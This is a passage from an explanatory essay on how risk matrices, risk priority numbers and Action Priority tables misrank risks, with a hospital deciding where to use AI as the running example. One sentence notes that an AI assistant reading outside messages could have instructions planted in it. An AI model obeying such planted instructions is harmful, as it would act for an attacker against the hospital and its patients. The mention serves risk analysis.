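Recolouring the cells or adding more of them can't remove such errors completely. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a risk stays the same size if its severity halves and its likelihood doubles. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

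Cox therefore required only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Under this standard, a top cell can't share an edge with a bottom cell, so the matrix needs at least three labels. The US military matrix passes this particular test, since none of its "high" cells touches a "low" one. The oil-industry magazine JPT describes a review of published papers in which most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, such as red cells that stood for less risk than some yellow ones.

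The most damaging part of the argument concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Suppose the two values always add up to 0.75:

| Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

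Every risk labelled "medium" here is smaller than every risk labelled "low". This happens because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are about equal, and the matrix labels those cases "low". Using the labels to pick the larger of a "low" and a "medium" risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

This pattern is probably common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that people have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. A hospital's failures will likely follow the same pattern, with many clumsy sentences and few fatal doses.

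### What defenders of the matrix can say

Vatanpour and colleagues also tested how much the problem matters in practice. They took 12 infections, from mild viruses to HIV, that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada between 1987 and 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, close to the −1 that would mean exactly opposite orders. Even so, the matrix ranked the recorded risks correctly, with those rated "medium" larger than those rated "low". The researchers got a reversal only after adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix then rated two invented hazards with risks of 0.21 and 0.50 as "medium", and a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as "low".

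This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was small, and the severity values were the researchers' own judgements. The "low" category also contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

Cox's two-by-two grid is also cruder than most real matrices, whose bands often grow by a constant factor. This limits how badly the labels can misrank risks. Suppose each band is ten times the one before on both axes, and cells on the same diagonal share a label. A risk can then be up to ten times larger than one on the next diagonal up, but never larger than one two diagonals up. A matrix like this can't put the top five risks in order, but it can separate trivial risks from grave ones, which is most of what a manager with 40 requests needs.

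In a passage that the information company Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox accepted that matrices can be "very useful" if probability and consequence are positively correlated. But a team can't easily tell whether its risks meet that condition without estimating them, and once it has those estimates, it hardly needs the matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* listed the flaws in 2021, more than a decade after Cox's paper, to explain them to people who use matrices without question.

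### Reading words, numbers and colours

A matrix also depends on people agreeing on what its words mean. Wolters Kluwer compares two definitions of "improbable". One is "virtually improbable and unrealistic", and the other is that an incident would take a rare combination of factors. An outdated record that gets past the pharmacist on a busy Friday fits the second definition but not the first. Two doctors could agree that a failure is "unlikely" while one expects it in 1 letter in 100 and the other in 1 in 10,000. According to the international standard on risk assessment, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, the scales are hard to define unambiguously and ratings tend to vary significantly between raters.

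Putting numbers on the axes helps only if people understand them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants compared imaginary flood risks on scales where each step was five times as large as the one before. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.60 of 18 comparison questions correctly on average, and people who read a short paragraph instead answered 7.21, which was not a significant difference.

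In the second experiment, participants averaged 7.61 correct answers when the axes were numbered 1 to 5, as usual, and 10.39 when they were numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was told that each step meant a fivefold increase, but people who saw 1 to 5 had to remember this while comparing the risks. The participants were not risk managers, who might do better. Still, a hospital can easily write "1 in 1,000" next to "occasional".

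Probabilities have a similar weakness. Pighin et al. (2023) found that people could choose differently between a sure loss and a gamble depending on whether the same chance was written as "1 in X" (such as 1 in 100) or with larger numbers (such as 10 in 1,000). The effect disappeared when one option was clearly better.

Colours may distort decisions as well. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre report that people prefer to move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people show this bias most. This could mislead a hospital about its discharge letters, which are "high" risk because their 11.6 wrong doses per 10,000 are just above the limit for "serious". Either halving the copying mistakes or having the consultant confirm the drug list would lower the rating to "serious", but the consultant's confirmation would prevent more than three times as many wrong doses.

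### Multiplying ranks

The ratings behind RPNs are only ranks, although RPNs look more precise than labels. A rank shows which of two failures is worse, but not by how much. On the occurrence scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, a score of 10 stands for a frequency more than 500 times as high as a score of 1. Multiplying the scores treats an 8 as twice a 4, which the scale doesn't justify. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on risk assessment in IT security, gives an example in which scenarios with the same product have risks that differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

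This can put a minor failure above a grave one:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Grave | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |

The minor failure might be a letter with the wrong ward telephone number, and the grave one a letter with another patient's drug list. Ranking the minor failure higher may be right if the wrong drug list is almost always caught in time. But multiplying the scores can't establish that, because the scales give no basis for letting two points of detection offset six points of severity.

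The numbers are also coarser than a range of 1 to 1,000 suggests. Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but have only 120 different products. No RPN can be a multiple of 11 or 13, and none lies between 900 and 1,000. Many combinations therefore share an RPN. For example, 24 combinations give 72, including 9 × 4 × 2 and 2 × 4 × 9.

Such ties occur in real analyses. In *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), two failures had an RPN of 72. One, with a severity of 9, was treating a patient with a seriously wrong version of the plan. The other was a collision between parts of the treatment machine.

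For failures A and B, the RPN comes close to the fault tree, with B scoring 1.8 times as high as A and causing 2.2 times as many wrong doses. This is mostly luck, because two errors in the scores partly cancel. The detection scores, 9 for B and 4 for A, have a ratio of 2.25, but an outdated record (B) is 3.3 times as likely as a copying mistake (A) to get past both checks. The occurrence scores understate how much more often A happens.

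### Action Priority

The car industry has moved away from the RPN. In 2019, its US and German associations introduced Action Priority, which keeps the three ratings but doesn't multiply them. Instead, the team looks up each combination in a table that assigns one of three labels. "High" means the team must act, "medium" means it should, and "low" means it could. Severity carries the most weight in the table and detection the least.

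The industry that made the RPN popular has gone back to labels, though better ones than a matrix of severity and frequency provides. The table also accounts for detection, so it can distinguish between failures that are equally severe and common. It lets experts decide in advance that a severe failure outranks a minor one, instead of relying on multiplied scores.

Rangel and colleagues compared the two approaches on 63 ways in which ordinary radiotherapy can go wrong. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated every failure. The group then selected the priorities in two ways. One was to take everything with a "high" or "medium" label. The other was to take the top quarter of the RPNs plus every failure with a severity of 8 or more. Because the physicists didn't agree on all the ratings, the group tried three ways of combining them:

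| Ratings used | Selected by Action Priority | Selected by RPN and severity |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all nine physicists | 8 | 24 |
| The worst rating from any physicist | 38 | 30 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detection | 7 | 30 |

Rangel and colleagues based their main comparison on the last row, where all seven failures with a "high" or "medium" label were also on the longer list. They conclude that Action Priority gives clearer guidance and seems less sensitive to differences between raters. It is also plausibly faster, since picking priorities from RPNs took more than twice as long. Adding or removing failures changed which ones were in the top quarter, whereas a label from the table doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

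The claim about sensitivity is harder to accept. Depending on how the group combined the same ratings, Action Priority selected from 7 to 38 failures, while the RPN method selected 24 to 30. Part of the RPN method's stability is artificial, because a top quarter of 63 failures always contains about 16. But a hospital that switched to Action Priority to avoid arguments about ratings might still have them.

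A shorter list isn't necessarily better either. With the ratings in the last row, a collision between the machine and a patient had a severity of 9 and an RPN of 108, but its label was "low". That label may be reasonable for a rare event that staff would notice. The study doesn't show which list is better, because nobody compared either one with what later went wrong.

### Raters disagree most about detection

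Even with a perfect formula, the ranking would depend on who gave the ratings. The Ontario physicists narrowed their differences by discussing the failures and rewriting them as concrete scenarios, but they still agreed less on detection than on severity or occurrence.

Raters can disagree more when they come from different professions. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) had three physicists and three radiation therapists in Singapore rate parts of the same workflow. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when all raters agree perfectly. Among the physicists alone, agreement on detection was 0.95 for one part of the workflow and 0.89 for another. Adding the therapists' ratings lowered it to 0.39 and 0.30. The physicists' near-perfect agreement may have reflected a shared point of view more than accurate ratings. The therapists run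 the machine during treatment, so they may well know better which problems someone would notice there.

Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, compared two US cancer centres that use the same machine to irradiate the whole body. Thirteen people rated a shared list of 87 failures. One rater's highest risk priority number (RPN) was 90 and another's was 420, so if both had used the common threshold of 125, only the second would have had any failures to act on. Only 6 failures appeared in both centres' top 20. Some of the difference between the centres is legitimate, because they calculate and check doses differently, so the same failure may be more likely or harder to spot in one of them.

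These studies are about radiotherapy equipment, not AI systems, but detection is probably no easier to judge when a language model does one of the steps. For the discharge letter, a disagreement about detection could reverse the ranking. Someone who trusted neither check very much might give both failures a detection score of 7. A would then score 8 × 5 × 7 = 280 and B would score 8 × 4 × 7 = 224, so the hospital would pay for a better model while the records stayed out of date.

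People disagree about probabilities too, but probabilities can be tested. If one doctor thinks the ward catches 90% of copying mistakes and another thinks it catches half, the hospital can plant some errors and count how many the ward catches. That count can't show whether a detection score should be 7 or 4 unless the team has first written down which catch rate each score stands for. The same applies to labels, so each label needs a numerical range.

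### Where probabilities mislead

A fault tree avoids the arithmetic problems of the RPN, but a precise ranking can still be the wrong basis for a decision. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the kind of probabilities engineers use for reactors is generally unsuitable for terrorism. Attackers look for information and compare their options before they act, so the likelihood of each attack depends partly on what the defenders do. This problem doesn't arise with a worn valve or an outdated record, but it could arise if an AI assistant reads messages from outside the hospital, because someone could plant instructions in them. A low estimate for one route of attack might lead the hospital to leave it unguarded, which would make that route more attractive.

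Labels, RPNs and probabilities share another limit when they are used to rank risks. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list does not always reduce risk the most for the money, because the benefits of different repairs can be uncertain and correlated. For example, two repairs may prevent the same errors. Suppose the doctor's software could reveal every copying mistake, preventing 3.6 wrong doses per 10,000 letters, and a better model would prevent 1.8 on its own. Both repairs might be on the list, but once the software works, the better model prevents no further wrong doses. A team can see this in a fault tree by changing both figures at once, but if it has only two scores or two labels, it has to notice the overlap itself.

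### The cost of analysis and the missing evidence

The more informative methods take time that many teams don't have. Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced FMEA to a children's department at a Finnish university hospital. Staff proposed 19 topics over six months:

| Outcome | Topics |
|---|---|
| Completed | 8 |
| Stopped by lack of time | 7 |
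| Judged unnecessary by the person in charge | 3 |
| No suitable process found | 1 |

The eight completed analyses were small. Each took a team of three to six people 2 to 4 hours, and together they took about 100 person-hours, not counting preparation. The department had also simplified the scales, so the highest possible risk priority number (RPN) was 100. The topics included a new patient app, infusion pumps and glass bottles for breast milk. The teams listed 59 failures and planned 52 corrective actions, which is a good result for the time it took.

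Whether patients became safer is unknown. Färlin-Helin and colleagues did not report what happened when staff carried out the actions, and there was no comparison group. They add that FMEA studies in general seldom report a reduction in failures. (The method doesn't prevent clerical mistakes either. In the published table, one of the two highest RPNs is 36, but the ratings beside it multiply to 24.)

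The evidence for labels is no better. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. Sutherland and colleagues measured how well people understood a matrix, and Rangel and colleagues measured which failures each method selected, but neither study tracked the results of decisions. None of this research shows that teams using one method, whether probabilities, scores or labels, have fewer failures than teams using another. The case for probabilities rests on logic and worked examples, which are good evidence that labels can mislead but poor evidence of how often they do.

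Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same simulated workflow and repair budget, assigning each team a method, and then running the repaired workflows to count the remaining wrong doses. They would also have to count the hours each method takes, since a team could have used three days spent on a fault tree to make repairs.

### Labels first, then analysis where it matters

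Until someone runs such a test, the sensible course is to use labels for sorting tasks and save the slower methods for the tasks that need them. For a hospital with 40 requests to use AI, this could work as follows:

1. Label each task by the worst plausible harm and by whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect. If nobody knows how often the AI fails, likelihood shouldn't lower the label.
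2. For the tasks with the highest labels, list the failure modes separately. Write down who would notice each one, from what information, and how many people it could affect before somebody stopped it.
3. Estimate probabilities only where they could change a decision. The hospital can choose between repairing the records and buying a better model once it knows roughly how common each error is and how many copying mistakes the doctors catch.
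4. Pick a few "low" tasks at random each year and analyse them as if they were "high".

Forty analyses of the Finnish size would take about 500 person-hours, while five would take a little over 60. Most of the danger in this arrangement comes from tasks wrongly labelled "low", because they get no further attention, whereas a task wrongly labelled "high" only takes the hospital a few hours to analyse. The random picks, and the rule that a task is labelled "high" when two people disagree about it, are meant to guard against wrong "low" labels.

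Rangel and colleagues suggest adding a fourth rating for the number of people affected, because 6 of the 17 failures they listed for the treatment machine could affect many patients before the next routine check. A fourth rating would have all the same problems as the three already being multiplied, so the hospital would do better to record the estimate in plain units, such as "up to 56 letters in two weeks".
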